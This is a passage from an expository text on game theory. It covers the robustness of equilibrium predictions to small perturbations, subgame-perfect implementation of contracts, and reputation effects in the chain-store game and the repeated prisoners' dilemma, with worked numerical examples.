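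Player 2 might also assume that player 1 continued for a reason. "Continue, then stop" always gives player 1 less than stopping at once, so player 2 infers that he plans to continue again. This is forward induction, which interprets a surprising move as deliberate where possible. *On Forward Induction* (Govindan and Wilson, 2009) bases its version on Reny's weakly sequential equilibrium. This version requires players to believe, where possible, that the others are using strategies that would be optimal in some weakly sequential equilibrium with the same outcome.

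Continuing twice passes this test for the outcome in which player 1 stops at once. In one equilibrium with that outcome, player 2 would continue half the time, so continuing twice would earn player 1 an average of 2, the same as stopping at once. "Continue, then stop" fails because stopping is never optimal at the last move. If player 1 continues once, player 2 must therefore expect him to continue again, so she continues too, and stopping at once is no longer his best choice. Reny found that extra restrictions on beliefs restore the backward-induction outcome in generic games where everyone sees every move.

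Another way to remove the stopping equilibrium is to assume that worse mistakes are much rarer. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium of 1978 makes them infinitely rarer. If player 2 continues by mistake 1% of the time, "continue, then stop" is a worse mistake for player 1 than continuing twice, but only by 0.03. Player 2 must therefore treat it as negligibly rare compared with continuing twice, so she continues. Wolitzky objects that people who try harder to avoid worse mistakes would make them less often, but not infinitely less often. A difference of 0.03 hardly seems enough to overturn a belief that one plan is at least twice as likely as the other. The assumption is even harder to defend if the deviator is a penalised type, because he loses nothing by playing "continue, then stop".

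Even without types, doubts about other players can change what backward induction predicts. *Backward induction with players who doubt others' faultlessness* assumes that a player who works out the best choice at a later point in the game gives a small probability to the others reaching a different conclusion from the same analysis. In a long centipede game, this doubt is enough to overturn the prediction that players do not cooperate, even though nobody tries to build a reputation or interprets a past move as a signal.

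## Which predictions survive every small perturbation?

In the three-move game, a rare type who continues and then stops supports the stopping equilibrium, but a rare type who always continues destroys it. With the second type, player 2 expects anyone who continues to do so again, so she continues too, and the normal type would then rather continue than stop.

If some perturbation supports a prediction, an analyst cannot safely reject it. Before relying on it, she needs to know whether it holds in all of them. Kajii and Morris (2020) use this distinction to organise the literature in *Refinements and higher-order beliefs*, a survey written in 1997. Allowing fewer perturbations makes it harder for an equilibrium to be supported by at least one of them, but easier for it to survive them all.

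Takahashi and Tercieux apply the more demanding test to game trees. They call an outcome robust if every perturbed game in which the unusual types are rare enough has an equilibrium in which the normal types nearly reproduce it. The unusual types can have any payoffs within a fixed bound, can be correlated, and can know something about other players' payoffs. Each player has only one normal type.

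### When the outcome survives but the behaviour does not

In their first example, player 1 stops or continues. If he continues, player 2 gives a firm or a soft reply. Nature selects one of two versions of the payoffs, and only player 1 sees which. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| How the game ends | Likely version (probability 1 − ε) | Unlikely version (probability ε) |
|---|---|---|
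| Player 1 stops | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 continues, firm reply | 1, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Player 1 continues, soft reply | 3, 0 | 4, 2 |

The original game has only the likely version. Player 2 would reply firmly, because that gives a payoff of 1 rather than 0, so player 1 stops. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and neither player is indifferent at any point.

The normal type cannot always stop in the perturbed game, because player 2 would then reply softly to anyone who continued. If ε is below one half, he cannot always continue either, because player 2 would reply firmly and the normal type would get 1 instead of 2. He must therefore randomise.

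Let p be the probability that he continues. A firm reply gives player 2 a payoff of 1 in both versions, while a soft reply gives her 0 in the likely version and 2 in the unlikely one. She is willing to randomise only if the two versions are equally likely when she moves. This requires (1 − ε)p = ε, so

p = ε / (1 − ε).

If she replies softly with probability r, continuing is worth 3r + (1 − r) to the normal type. When r is 1/2, this equals the 2 he gets from stopping.

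With ε = 0.001, the normal type stops 99.9% of the time, so the outcome hardly changes. But player 2 now gives a soft reply half the time, however small ε becomes. An analyst can still use backward induction to predict how the game ends, but not how player 2 would respond to a surprise.

The effect does not depend on player 1 knowing something about player 2's payoffs, as in this example. In another version, a third player moves after a soft reply. The normal third player leaves player 2 with 0, and an unusual one gives her 2. If the unusual types of players 1 and 3 occur together, player 2 takes a continuation as a sign that a soft reply will give her 2, even though all players know their own payoffs.

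### An outcome that one rare type destroys

Randomising does not always make an outcome survive every small perturbation. In Takahashi and Tercieux's second example, player 1 can stay out, which gives both players 2, or enter. After entry, he chooses U or D while player 2 chooses L or R. (U, L) gives him 3 and her 1, (D, R) gives him 1 and her 3, and the other combinations give both 0. This second stage is a battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to coordinate but disagree about how.

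Player 1 enters if he expects U and L, and stays out if he expects D and R. Both outcomes are subgame perfect. Suppose that with probability ε, player 1 is a type who gets 3 from entering and choosing U, whatever player 2 does, and 0 from entering and choosing D. This type always enters and chooses U, as a penalised type with that plan would. Player 2's payoffs stay the same.

If the normal type always stayed out, player 2 would expect any entrant to be the unusual type and play U, so she would choose L. The normal type could then get 3 by entering instead of 2 by staying out. He would randomise between entering and staying out only if entering were also worth exactly 2. D never gives him more than 1, so he would have to choose U after entering. But if both types chose U, player 2 would choose L and entering would be worth 3. The normal type therefore always enters, even if the unusual type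 has a probability of one in a million.

Repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies gives the same answer. Entering and choosing D gives player 1 at most 1, so staying out dominates it. Once that strategy is deleted, L is never worse for player 2 than R and is sometimes better. Once R is deleted too, player 1 gets 3 by entering and choosing U, so he enters.

Takahashi and Tercieux show that every robust outcome comes from an equilibrium that survives this procedure, but some outcomes that survive it are not robust. Dekel and Fudenberg could justify only one round of weak deletion because they allowed any small doubt that might make a strategy reasonable. For instance, a small chance that player 1 enters and then chooses D would justify R. A robust outcome must also survive the doubts that make R unreasonable.

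### Why a robust outcome usually exists

Takahashi and Tercieux prove that every game with finitely many equilibrium outcomes has at least one robust outcome. This condition holds for almost all payoffs, but it can fail when payoffs are exactly tied. If a single player chooses between two actions with the same payoff, a tiny chance that one has a higher payoff can make her choose it for certain. A tiny chance that the other has a higher payoff can make her choose that one instead, so neither outcome is robust.

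The proof uses hyperstability, which Kohlberg and Mertens introduced in 1986. We can perturb a game by writing it as a table of strategies, adding duplicates of some strategies, and then changing any of the payoffs slightly. A set of equilibria is hyperstable if every table produced this way has an equilibrium close to the set. Kohlberg and Mertens showed that every finite game has a connected hyperstable set.

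A perturbed game is one of these altered tables. In the first example, a strategy for player 1 specifies what each of his two types does. With ε = 0.01, the players' expected payoffs before Nature moves are:

| Normal type's plan, unusual type's plan | Firm reply | Soft reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, stop | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stop, continue | 2.01, 1.99 | 2.02, 2 |
| Continue, stop | 1.01, 1.01 | 2.99, 0.02 |
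| Continue, continue | 1.02, 1 | 3.01, 0.02 |

If ε were zero, the unusual type's actions would not affect the payoffs, so the first two rows would be duplicates, and so would the last two. Because payoffs are bounded, a small ε changes each entry only slightly. The perturbed game must therefore have an equilibrium near the hyperstable set.

Every equilibrium in that set has the same outcome, because the set is connected and there are only finitely many equilibrium outcomes. In the first example, the set contains every equilibrium in which player 1 stops and player 2 would reply firmly with a probability between 1/2 and 1. Backward induction selects the equilibrium at one end of this range, and the perturbation moves play close to the other end with little effect on the outcome.

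### Necessary conditions and backward induction

A robust outcome must also be stable, another of Kohlberg and Mertens's conditions. An outcome is stable if some equilibrium stays close to it when players rarely slip into other plans, whatever the relative probabilities of those slips. Takahashi and Tercieux show that an outcome is stable exactly when it survives every small chance of commitment types that are independent and carry no information about other players' payoffs.

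A stable outcome may not survive every small perturbation, because types can be correlated. Suppose that in the outside-option game, a third player with the same payoffs as player 1 chooses between U and D in his place. Staying out is then stable. But if an unusual player 1, who always enters, tends to occur together with an unusual player 3, who always chooses U, player 2 responds to entry with L. The normal player 3 then does best by choosing U, and the normal player 1 would rather enter than stay out.

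Every robust outcome also comes from some proper equilibrium, because it must survive a perturbation whose types produce the pattern of mistakes that properness assumes. In this perturbation, each player has one type for every set of plans. Each type is penalized for using a plan outside its set, and types with larger sets are much more likely than types with smaller ones. A type uses a bad plan only if its set contains nothing better. Adding a better plan to that set gives a much more common type, which uses the better plan instead. Bad plans are therefore rare relative to better ones.

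Properness is not sufficient either. In the outside-option game, staying out is a proper equilibrium outcome. If player 2 plans to choose R, player 1 gets a higher payoff from entering and choosing D than from entering and choosing U. D is then the more likely mistake, and R is player 2's best response to it. Yet adding a small probability of the type that chooses U eliminates this outcome.

These results imply that the backward-induction outcome is the only robust one in games where everyone sees every move and no player gets the same payoff at two different ends. At least one outcome is robust, and it must come from a proper equilibrium, which in these games always gives the backward-induction outcome. In the three-move game, the only robust outcome is therefore the one in which both players continue and get 3. The result applies to a fixed tree, and how rare the unusual types must be can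 depend on that tree, so a longer game may require a smaller ε.

### Many normal types

In *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (1995, published in 1997), Kajii and Morris allow each player to have any number of normal types, which all have the original payoffs but differ in what they believe about the other players. They require only that, with probability close to 1, every player knows that his own payoffs are the original ones, so a small doubt about payoffs can spread through the players' beliefs about each other.

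Three players each choose heads, tails or safe. Player 1's opponent is player 3, player 2's is player 1, and player 3's is player 2. Safe pays 1/4. A player who chooses heads or tails gets 1 if his choice differs from his opponent's, −1 if it matches, and 0 if the opponent plays safe. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays safe, and anyone who deviated alone would get 0 instead of 1/4.

Now let Nature draw a number from 0, 1, 2 and so on, each slightly less likely than the one before. Each player learns only which group contains the number:

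- player 1: {0, 1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and so on
- player 2: {0}, {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and so on
- player 3: {0, 1}, {2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7} and so on

At 0 and 1, which have a total probability of ε, player 3 does best by playing heads whatever the others do. At 0, player 2 does best by playing tails, again whatever the others do. Otherwise, everyone has the original payoffs.

If player 1 learns that the number is 0, 1 or 2, he thinks player 3 chooses heads with probability at least 2/3. Tails therefore gives him at least 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which is better than safe. If player 2 learns that the number is 1, 2 or 3, she thinks player 1 chooses tails with probability at least 2/3, so she chooses heads. The same reasoning applies in turn to every remaining number.

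| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | tails | tails | tails | heads | heads | heads | tails |
| Player 2 | tails | heads | heads | heads | tails | tails | tails |
| Player 3 | heads | heads | tails | tails | tails | heads | heads |

Nobody ever plays safe, however small ε is, so this game has no robust equilibrium in Kajii and Morris's sense. The doubt spreads because each type's choice depends on what a neighbouring type will do, and a smaller ε requires a longer chain of types. Every strict equilibrium survives if the number of states has a fixed limit or the players' types are independent.

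Some predictions survive even long chains. Suppose two players each get 3 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B and 0 if they choose differently. A is the best choice for a player who thinks the other will choose A with probability at least 2/5, and the threshold for B is 3/5. Kajii and Morris prove that an equilibrium is robust if these thresholds add up to less than 1 across all players. They add up to 4/5 for A and 6/5 for B, and only A is robust.

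Each player can safely choose A if she believes, with probability at least 2/5, that the other player has the original payoffs and holds the same kind of belief, and so on without end. The proof depends on bounding the probability that such beliefs fail, which is at most 3ε in this game. With ε = 0.01, some equilibrium therefore has both players choosing A at least 97% of the time. When the two players' required probabilities add up to 1 or more, no such bound exists, and the beliefs can fail everywhere even if ε is tiny.

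Takahashi and Tercieux's result for backward induction still holds with several normal types if the number of normal types and their relative probabilities stay fixed as ε shrinks. Takahashi and Tercieux leave open whether it holds when the number can grow.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Kajii and Morris still require the original payoffs to be very likely before anyone learns anything. Weinstein and Yildiz drop this requirement in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007). They argue that there is often no earlier stage at which the players shared a belief, and that a researcher can learn only a limited amount about what people think others think. They therefore treat two situations as close if the players have nearly the same beliefs about payoffs, about one another's beliefs, and so on up to some high but finite level.

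They illustrate this with a game that Rubinstein introduced in 1989. Two players can attack or hold back. A joint attack gives each player a payoff of 2/5, attacking alone gives −3/5, and holding back gives 0. If these payoffs are common knowledge, attacking together and holding back together are both equilibria.

Suppose instead that, with probability 1/2, the value of a joint attack is −2/5, in which case attacking is never worthwhile. Player 1 sees the value and, if it is 2/5, his computer sends a message. The computers then automatically confirm each message they receive until one is lost. Each message is lost with probability 1/2. A player 2 who receives nothing thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the value is −2/5, so she holds back. A player 1 who gets no confirmation thinks there is a 2/3 chance that she received nothing, so he holds back too. By the same reasoning, they hold back even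 after a hundred messages, when each knows that the value is 2/5, knows that the other knows it, and so on for about a hundred levels.

If the alternative value is 6/5 instead of −2/5, attacking is always the better choice at that value, and the same chain of reasoning leads everyone to attack. After enough messages, a researcher who knows the players' beliefs only up to some fixed level could not tell the two situations apart. Kajii and Morris's test requires the original payoffs to have a probability close to 1, so under it small perturbations can force the players to hold back but not to attack.

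Weinstein and Yildiz prove the general result that a small change in beliefs can make any rationalizable action the only rationalizable one. An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the others' actions that allows only actions they could justify in the same way. The only predictions that survive all such changes are therefore those that hold for every rationalizable action, and no refinement adds further predictions that survive.

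*Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2012) extends the result to games that can go on forever. In an infinitely repeated game with patient enough players, a small perturbation can make almost any feasible payoffs the only rationalizable ones, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold him to. This holds even if the players are unsure only about the stage-game payoffs.

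Changes in beliefs can also produce behaviour that the players do not expect. In a prisoners' dilemma played twice, tit-for-tat is rationalizable, so a small change in beliefs can make it a player's only rationalizable plan. Two such players cooperate in both rounds, although both thought this outcome unlikely beforehand. Each is willing to cooperate in the second round only because the other's first move has changed his beliefs about the payoffs.

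The theorem assumes that nothing about the payoffs is common knowledge. *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* argues that this often makes the robustness test unnecessarily demanding. If some things are common knowledge, such as who knows which facts, an analyst may be able to make sharper predictions.

### Contracts that rely on subgame perfection

These results matter for contracts about facts that both parties can see but a court cannot verify. In 1988, Moore and Repullo showed how to design a game whose only subgame-perfect equilibrium makes the parties report such facts truthfully. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, test an example in which a good is worth 14 to a buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. The buyer should pay exactly what it is worth to him. The game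 has these steps:

- The buyer announces the quality. If he says "high", he pays 14 and the game ends.
- If he says "low" and the seller does not challenge him, he pays 10 and the game ends.
- If she challenges him, he pays a fine of 9 and can buy the good for 6. If he buys it, she receives the 6 and a reward of 9. If he refuses, she pays a fine of 9, and each of them gets the good with probability one half.

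Suppose the buyer and seller both know that the quality is high. A buyer who said "low" would accept the offer after a challenge, because 14 − 6 = 8 is more than 14/2 = 7. The seller would therefore challenge and earn 15 instead of 10. The buyer would get 14 − 6 − 9 = −1, compared with 0 from telling the truth. If the quality is low, the buyer would refuse the offer, because 10 − 6 = 4 is less than 10/2 = 5. The seller therefore does not challenge a truthful announcement.

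Now suppose each party sees only a signal of the quality. Both signals are almost always right, and when they differ, the buyer's is almost certainly the correct one. If the seller expects the buyer to be truthful, she takes "low" as proof that he saw a low signal. She trusts his signal over her own, so she does not challenge him. A buyer with a high signal would therefore say "low" and pay 10 for a good worth about 14. However accurate the signals are, there is no equilibrium in which the buyer almost always tells the truth.

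If the errors instead make the low signal probably right whenever the two signals differ, there is also an equilibrium in which the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges. Aghion and colleagues prove that this problem affects every finite game of this kind, unless the desired rule satisfies a condition called Maskin monotonicity. The condition requires that a rule that selects a result in one situation also select it in any other situation where nobody likes that result less compared with the alternatives. The pricing rule violates this condition. When quality changes from low to high, a sale at 10 is at least as attractive to the buyer as before and the seller's preferences stay the same, but the rule changes the price from 10 to 14.

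These perturbations change only the parties' information and leave the payoffs for each quality the same. The rare types in earlier examples, by contrast, had unusual tastes.

Takahashi and Tercieux show that the right price can survive even when truthful behaviour does not. As in their first example, small probabilities of deviation keep the players willing to randomise. A buyer with a high signal gains 4 from lying if the seller does not challenge and loses 1 if she does, so he is willing to randomise if she challenges about 80% of the time. When she has a high signal and he says "low", she is willing to randomise if the probability that he is lying is 14/19. If both qualities are equally likely and the signals differ about one time in a thousand, he needs to lie only about 0.28% of the time, so he almost always pays what the good is worth.

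This only partly solves the problem, because bad equilibria can exist alongside the good one, and the parties must coordinate on the good one. The solution also requires every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the original game to give the desired result, including those in which players randomise. Takahashi and Tercieux point to a two-stage design by Chen and colleagues that avoids the bad equilibria if each party knows his own payoffs.

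*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, argues that people are usually better informed about their own preferences than others are, and considers only perturbations in which this holds. This restriction seems to rule out the errors behind the equilibrium in which the buyer always says "low", because under those errors the seller's low signal is more reliable than the buyer's high one. It does not rule out the errors that prevent truthful announcements, because under those the buyer has the better signal.

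Economists disagree about these designs partly because of what they imply about ownership. One reason for a firm to own an asset is that contracts cannot cover everything that matters, and a game that reliably revealed unverifiable facts would weaken that reason. Aghion and colleagues conclude that small doubts about a good's value greatly limit what such games can do. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which Moore and Repullo's design often failed to produce truthful announcements even when both parties knew exactly what the good was worth.

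## Why can a tiny probability change almost all of a long game?

Levine and colleagues test a prediction by fixing the game and making ε smaller. Economists who study reputation instead fix ε, at one in a thousand for example, and make the game longer. The two procedures can lead to opposite but correct conclusions about the same game.

Suppose the chain-store game has Selten's payoffs, except that with probability ε the incumbent enjoys fighting. The table gives the percentage of towns in which the entrant is certain to stay out in Kreps and Wilson's solution.

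| ε | 20 towns | 100 towns | 1,000 towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 85% | 97% | 99.7% |
| One in a thousand | 55% | 91% | 99.1% |
| One in a million | 5% | 81% | 98.1% |
| One in a billion | 0% | 71% | 97.1% |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 0% | 1% | 90.1% |

The percentage falls to zero down each column. Once ε is small enough for the length of the series, even the first entrant comes in, and the normal incumbent almost always accommodates her. The percentage rises towards 100 along each row, so any ε, however small, matters in a long enough series.

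The incumbent's average payoff per town jumps in the same way. As the series grows longer, the average approaches the full monopoly payoff for any ε above zero, but stays at the payoff from accommodating if ε is zero.

This is consistent with the earlier argument that a small perturbation cannot create new Nash outcomes. That argument required ε to be below g/(g + 2B), where g is what a player could gain by switching strategy and B is the largest possible payoff. Payoffs in a repeated game are summed over all rounds, so B grows with the length of the game. The gain from one well-timed defection does not grow, so the threshold for ε shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

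In a game with no last period, a player's patience matters in the way that length does in a finite game, because a player whose discount factor δ is close to 1 gives weight to many future periods. *Order of limits in reputations* (Dalkıran, 2016) studies such a player facing a series of opponents who each play once and see only noisy signals of her past actions. For any fixed δ, however close to 1, if the opponents' doubt about her type is small enough, every equilibrium payoff is close to one from the original game. The large effects arise when δ approaches 1 while the doubt stays the same.

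### The chain store with a tough incumbent

Kreps and Wilson write the payoffs in each town as follows, where a is more than 1 and b is between 0 and 1.

| What happens | Entrant | Normal incumbent | Tough incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | a | a |
| Entrant enters, incumbent accommodates | b | 0 | −1 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | b − 1 | −1 | 0 |

Selten's payoffs fit this table with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, after a change of units that does not affect anyone's choices. Kreps and Wilson call the normal incumbent weak. They count the towns backwards, so n is the number of entrants who have yet to decide, including the current one.

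For any ε above zero, the normal incumbent cannot be certain to accommodate in every town. If it were, a single fight would convince every later entrant that the incumbent was tough, as Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*. The normal incumbent could then lose 1 in the first town and gain *a* in each of the others. It cannot be certain to fight in every town either, because in the last one it has nobody left to deter.

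We can find what happens between these extremes by starting from the last town, where the normal incumbent accommodates and the tough one fights. An entrant who thinks the incumbent is tough with probability p therefore expects a payoff of b − p from entering, so she enters if p is below b.

Now suppose two entrants are left. If p is above b, the last entrant will stay out unless she sees an accommodation. The normal incumbent is then certain to fight, because fighting costs 1 and keeping her out is worth a. The first of the two entrants foresees this and stays out.

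If p is below b, the normal incumbent has to randomise. If it always fought, the last entrant would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway, so the incumbent would gain nothing by fighting. If it never fought, a fight would prove that it was tough, so it would want to fight. It therefore fights just often enough for a fight to raise the last entrant's belief to exactly b, which leaves her willing to enter or stay out. She stays out with probability 1/a. Fighting then gains the normal incumbent an expected (1/a) × a = 1 in the last town, which equals what it loses by fighting.

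The same reasoning works for any number of entrants. Suppose the next entrant will enter if her belief is below bⁿ⁻¹. When p is below that level, the normal incumbent fights with the probability f that makes the belief after a fight equal to bⁿ⁻¹. By Bayes' rule,

p / (p + (1 − p)f) = bⁿ⁻¹,

so

f = p(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) / ((1 − p)bⁿ⁻¹).

The denominator of the first fraction is the probability that the incumbent, whichever type it is, will fight, and it must equal p/bⁿ⁻¹. The current entrant therefore expects to gain b − p/bⁿ⁻¹ by entering, which is positive exactly when p is below bⁿ. The threshold for entry is b with one entrant left, b² with two, b³ with three, and so on. Because the threshold falls quickly as the number of remaining entrants rises, a modest reputation is enough to keep rivals out when many towns remain.

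In this equilibrium, the tough incumbent always fights. If the incumbent ever accommodates, everyone concludes that it is normal, and all the remaining entrants come in and share their markets. If an entrant stays out, beliefs about the incumbent do not change.

### The last few of a hundred towns

With b = 1/2, the thresholds are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. A belief of ε = 1/10 lies between 1/16 and 1/8, so an entrant stays out if at least four entrants are left, including her. With 100 entrants, the first 97 stay out. The table shows what each entrant would expect if she entered. Its last two rows assume that every earlier entrant since three were left came in, and that the incumbent fought each of them.

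| Entrants left | Belief that the incumbent is tough | Probability that the normal incumbent would fight | Probability of a fight | Entrant's expected payoff from entering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1/10 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1/10 | 7/9 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 1/10 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

With four entrants left, the normal incumbent would sometimes accommodate, but not often enough to make entry worthwhile. The first entrant to come in is the one who arrives when three are left. The formula gives the probability that the normal incumbent fights her as

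(0.1 × 3/4) / (0.9 × 1/4) = 1/3.

The entrant therefore faces a fight with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, and her expected payoff from entering is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If the incumbent fights, the belief that it is tough rises to 0.1/0.4 = 1/4.

That is exactly b², so the next entrant is undecided and stays out with probability 1/1.5 = 2/3. If she stays out, the belief remains at 1/4, which is below 1/2, so the last entrant comes in. If she enters, the normal incumbent again fights with probability 1/3. The total probability of a fight is then 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, and a fight raises the belief to (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2. The last entrant is then undecided too. If she enters, a normal incumbent would accommodate her because there are no later entrants to deter.

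Entrants stay out of the first 97 towns because the incumbent would fight if they entered. It never has to fight there, so its reputation is no better than it was at the start. In Selten's units, the normal incumbent expects 97 × 5 + 3 × 2 = $491 million, compared with $200 million if all 100 rivals entered and it accommodated them. With 20 towns, the first 17 entrants stay out and it expects $91 million, the sum Selten hoped to earn by planning to fight in the first 17 towns and accommodate in the last three.

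Every sequential equilibrium with plausible beliefs leads to the same play, except when ε exactly equals one of the thresholds. The result is also the same if a single rival has 100 opportunities to enter, as long as everyone knows her payoffs.

The effect requires the incumbent to care enough about the future. The normal incumbent loses 1 by fighting. If that fight kept out every later entrant in a very long series, the incumbent would gain at most aδ/(1 − δ) in later towns. With a = 1.5, fighting is worthwhile only if δ is above 0.4. Below that level, the normal incumbent accommodates the first rival who enters, and rivals enter whenever their belief is below b.

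The tough type can do more than make an existing threat credible. The original chain-store game cannot establish this, because it already has a Nash equilibrium in which nobody enters. Kreps and Wilson therefore consider another version, in which the entrant and incumbent choose at the same time and the aggressive action is strictly worse for the normal incumbent whatever the entrant does. The normal incumbent never chooses that action in any Nash equilibrium without the tough type, but chooses it in nearly every town of a long series once the tough type is added.

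### Why one in a thousand is enough

An entrant comes in only if she thinks the probability of a fight is at most b. By Bayes' rule, a fight then multiplies the belief that the incumbent is tough by at least 1/b. With b = 1/2, the belief at least doubles each time. If it starts at one in a thousand, ten doublings would take it above 1, which is impossible. So fewer than ten entrants can ever come in and meet a fight, however many towns there are.

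Rivals might therefore enter in at most the last log ε / log b towns. Making ε a thousand times smaller adds only about ten towns. A series of 1,000 towns allows many doublings, so rivals still stay out of 90% of the towns in the bottom row of the first table.

A long series also magnifies small errors, which can destroy a reputation. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, considers a firm that serves a new customer in each period and may be committed to high quality. Customers see only whether earlier sales turned out well. Suppose high quality gives a good result 80% of the time and low quality 40%, but customers believe that a committed firm would manage 81%. If the firm always provides high quality, about 80% of its results are good. This record fits a normal firm that provides high quality slightly better than it fits a committed one. After 10,000 sales, customers' odds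 that the firm is committed have typically fallen to about 4% of their original level.

Vong takes the limits in the order usual in reputation theory, first making the firm more patient and then shrinking the customers' error. In that order, a patient normal firm can earn no more than it could if everyone knew it was normal, even when the error is vanishingly small.

### What Milgrom and Roberts add

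Kreps and Wilson allow only two kinds of incumbent and give all the entrants the same payoffs. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the incumbent's cost of fighting can lie anywhere in a range, and only the incumbent knows it. Each entrant has her own private alternative to entering. The model also includes the rare types mentioned earlier, which always fight or always share.

With so many possible costs, nobody needs to randomise. The normal incumbent fights if its cost is below a cutoff, which is higher when more entrants are left. In the last town, no normal incumbent fights. After each fight, later entrants learn that the incumbent's cost is below the cutoff that applied at the time, so its reputation can take many values. Kreps and Wilson have to assume plausible beliefs to get a unique prediction, but Milgrom and Roberts do not.

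Some entrants have such poor alternatives that they would enter even if they were sure of a fight. Let q be the probability that an entrant is of this kind, and let c be the cost of a fight as a multiple of what the incumbent gains when an entrant stays out. An incumbent that is known to fight gets (1 − q) − qc on average in each later town. Early in a long series, it is therefore willing to fight if

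c < δ((1 − q) − qc) / (1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the incumbent will fight early entrants as long as one fight costs less than about 4.3 times the gain from a town without entry. A higher δ raises this limit, and so does a larger share of entrants who can be deterred. Milgrom and Roberts conclude more generally that a reputation is worth more when its owner can use it more often.

They also calculate how many entrants an incumbent would have to fight before the rest stayed out. Suppose an entrant gets 1 if the incumbent shares and 0 if it fights, and can get at least 0.75 elsewhere. She enters only if she thinks the chance of a fight is at most 1/4. Each fight therefore at least quadruples the probability that the incumbent is the type that always fights. If that probability, ε, starts at one in a thousand, an incumbent that fights every time will face at most 4 entrants. The limit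 is 9 if ε is one in a million and 14 if it is one in a billion.

Milgrom and Roberts then keep the number of entrants at two and let ε go to zero. The chance that a normal incumbent fights the first entrant also goes to zero, as Selten's argument requires, but the chance that a fight, if it happens, keeps the second entrant out does not. Kreps and Wilson's game behaves the same way. With a = 1.5 and b = 1/2, a normal incumbent fights the first of two entrants 0.1% of the time when ε = 0.001 and 0.01% of the time when ε = 0.0001. In both cases, a fight keeps the second entrant out with probability 2/3. So when the length is fixed and ε shrinks, what usually happens approaches the original prediction, but the response to a rare fight does not.

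An infinite series of entrants also allows deterrence, even without any doubt about the incumbent. Milgrom and Roberts show that such a series has an equilibrium in which the incumbent would fight any entrant and nobody enters. But it also has one in which everybody enters and the incumbent never fights, and uncountably many others. A small doubt in a long but finite series gives a single prediction.

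Milgrom and Roberts argue that when a firm operates in many markets that rivals see as similar, competition authorities should not assume that predatory price wars are too irrational to be common. Many economists had thought so because a price war costs more than it recovers in its own market. An absence of price wars would not show that the threat of one is empty, because an effective threat rarely has to be carried out.

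### When the entrant has a reputation too

Kreps and Wilson also consider a single rival who can enter repeatedly and is herself tough with probability γ. A tough entrant has b above 1, so she would rather enter and fight than stay out. A normal entrant can gain by pretending to be tough, just as a normal incumbent can.

The result is a war of attrition, in which each side loses money while the fight lasts and hopes the other will give up first. The game is very laborious to solve exactly when the players move in separate rounds, so Kreps and Wilson let them choose continuously over a period of length *T*. Each normal player gives up at a random time. If the entrant gave up with time *t* left, the normal incumbent would earn *at* over the remaining time. Fighting costs the incumbent 1 per unit of time, so it is willing to continue only if the entrant gives up at a rate of at least 1/(*at*).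 By the same reasoning, the incumbent must give up at a rate of (1 − *b*)/(*bt*) to keep a normal entrant fighting.

While neither gives up, each becomes more convinced that the other is tough. If p is the belief that the incumbent is tough and q is now the belief that the entrant is, the two rise together along the curve

q = p^(b/((1 − b)a)).

With a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 for the normal entrant, this is q = p^(2/3).

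Suppose ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05. On the curve, a p of 0.1 corresponds to a q of about 0.215, so the entrant's initial reputation of 0.05 is too weak to sustain a fight. She gives up immediately in about 77% of games. Because she gives up so often, entering raises the incumbent's belief that she is tough from 5% to 21.5%, and the war of attrition begins. It can last until only a tenth of the period is left, by which point any player still fighting must be tough.

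The normal incumbent's expected gain comes entirely from the chance that the entrant gives up immediately, because if the fight continues, its cost cancels the expected benefit. The incumbent therefore expects about 77% of the full monopoly payoff, compared with 100% if everyone knew that the entrant was normal. A 5% doubt about whether the entrant is normal thus reduces the value of the incumbent's own reputation by almost a quarter. If γ were above 0.215, the normal incumbent's expected payoff would be zero, and the incumbent, rather than the entrant, might give up immediately.

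The long fight occurs only if both sides have future payoffs to protect. If the incumbent instead faces a series of entrants who each play once and are either all tough or all normal, a normal first entrant has little reason to pretend to be tough and nearly always stays out. The normal incumbent, however, may well fight the first few entrants to discourage normal ones from posing as tough.

### A player who might be playing tit-for-tat

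In the repeated prisoners' dilemma, both players have a long future at stake even if only one has an uncertain type. Kreps and colleagues suppose that with probability ε, player 1 can only play tit-for-tat. They prove that in every sequential equilibrium, the normal player 1 imitates tit-for-tat until the last part of the game, and that this last part has a maximum length that does not depend on the total number of rounds. They prove this without working out the equilibrium in full.

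Here a and b are again the prisoners' dilemma payoffs and are unrelated to the chain store. A player gets a for defecting against a cooperator and b for cooperating against a defector. Mutual cooperation still gives each player 1.

The proof relies on two facts from earlier sections. Both players defect and get 0 once it is common knowledge that player 1 is normal, and even the normal player 1 defects if player 2 has just defected.

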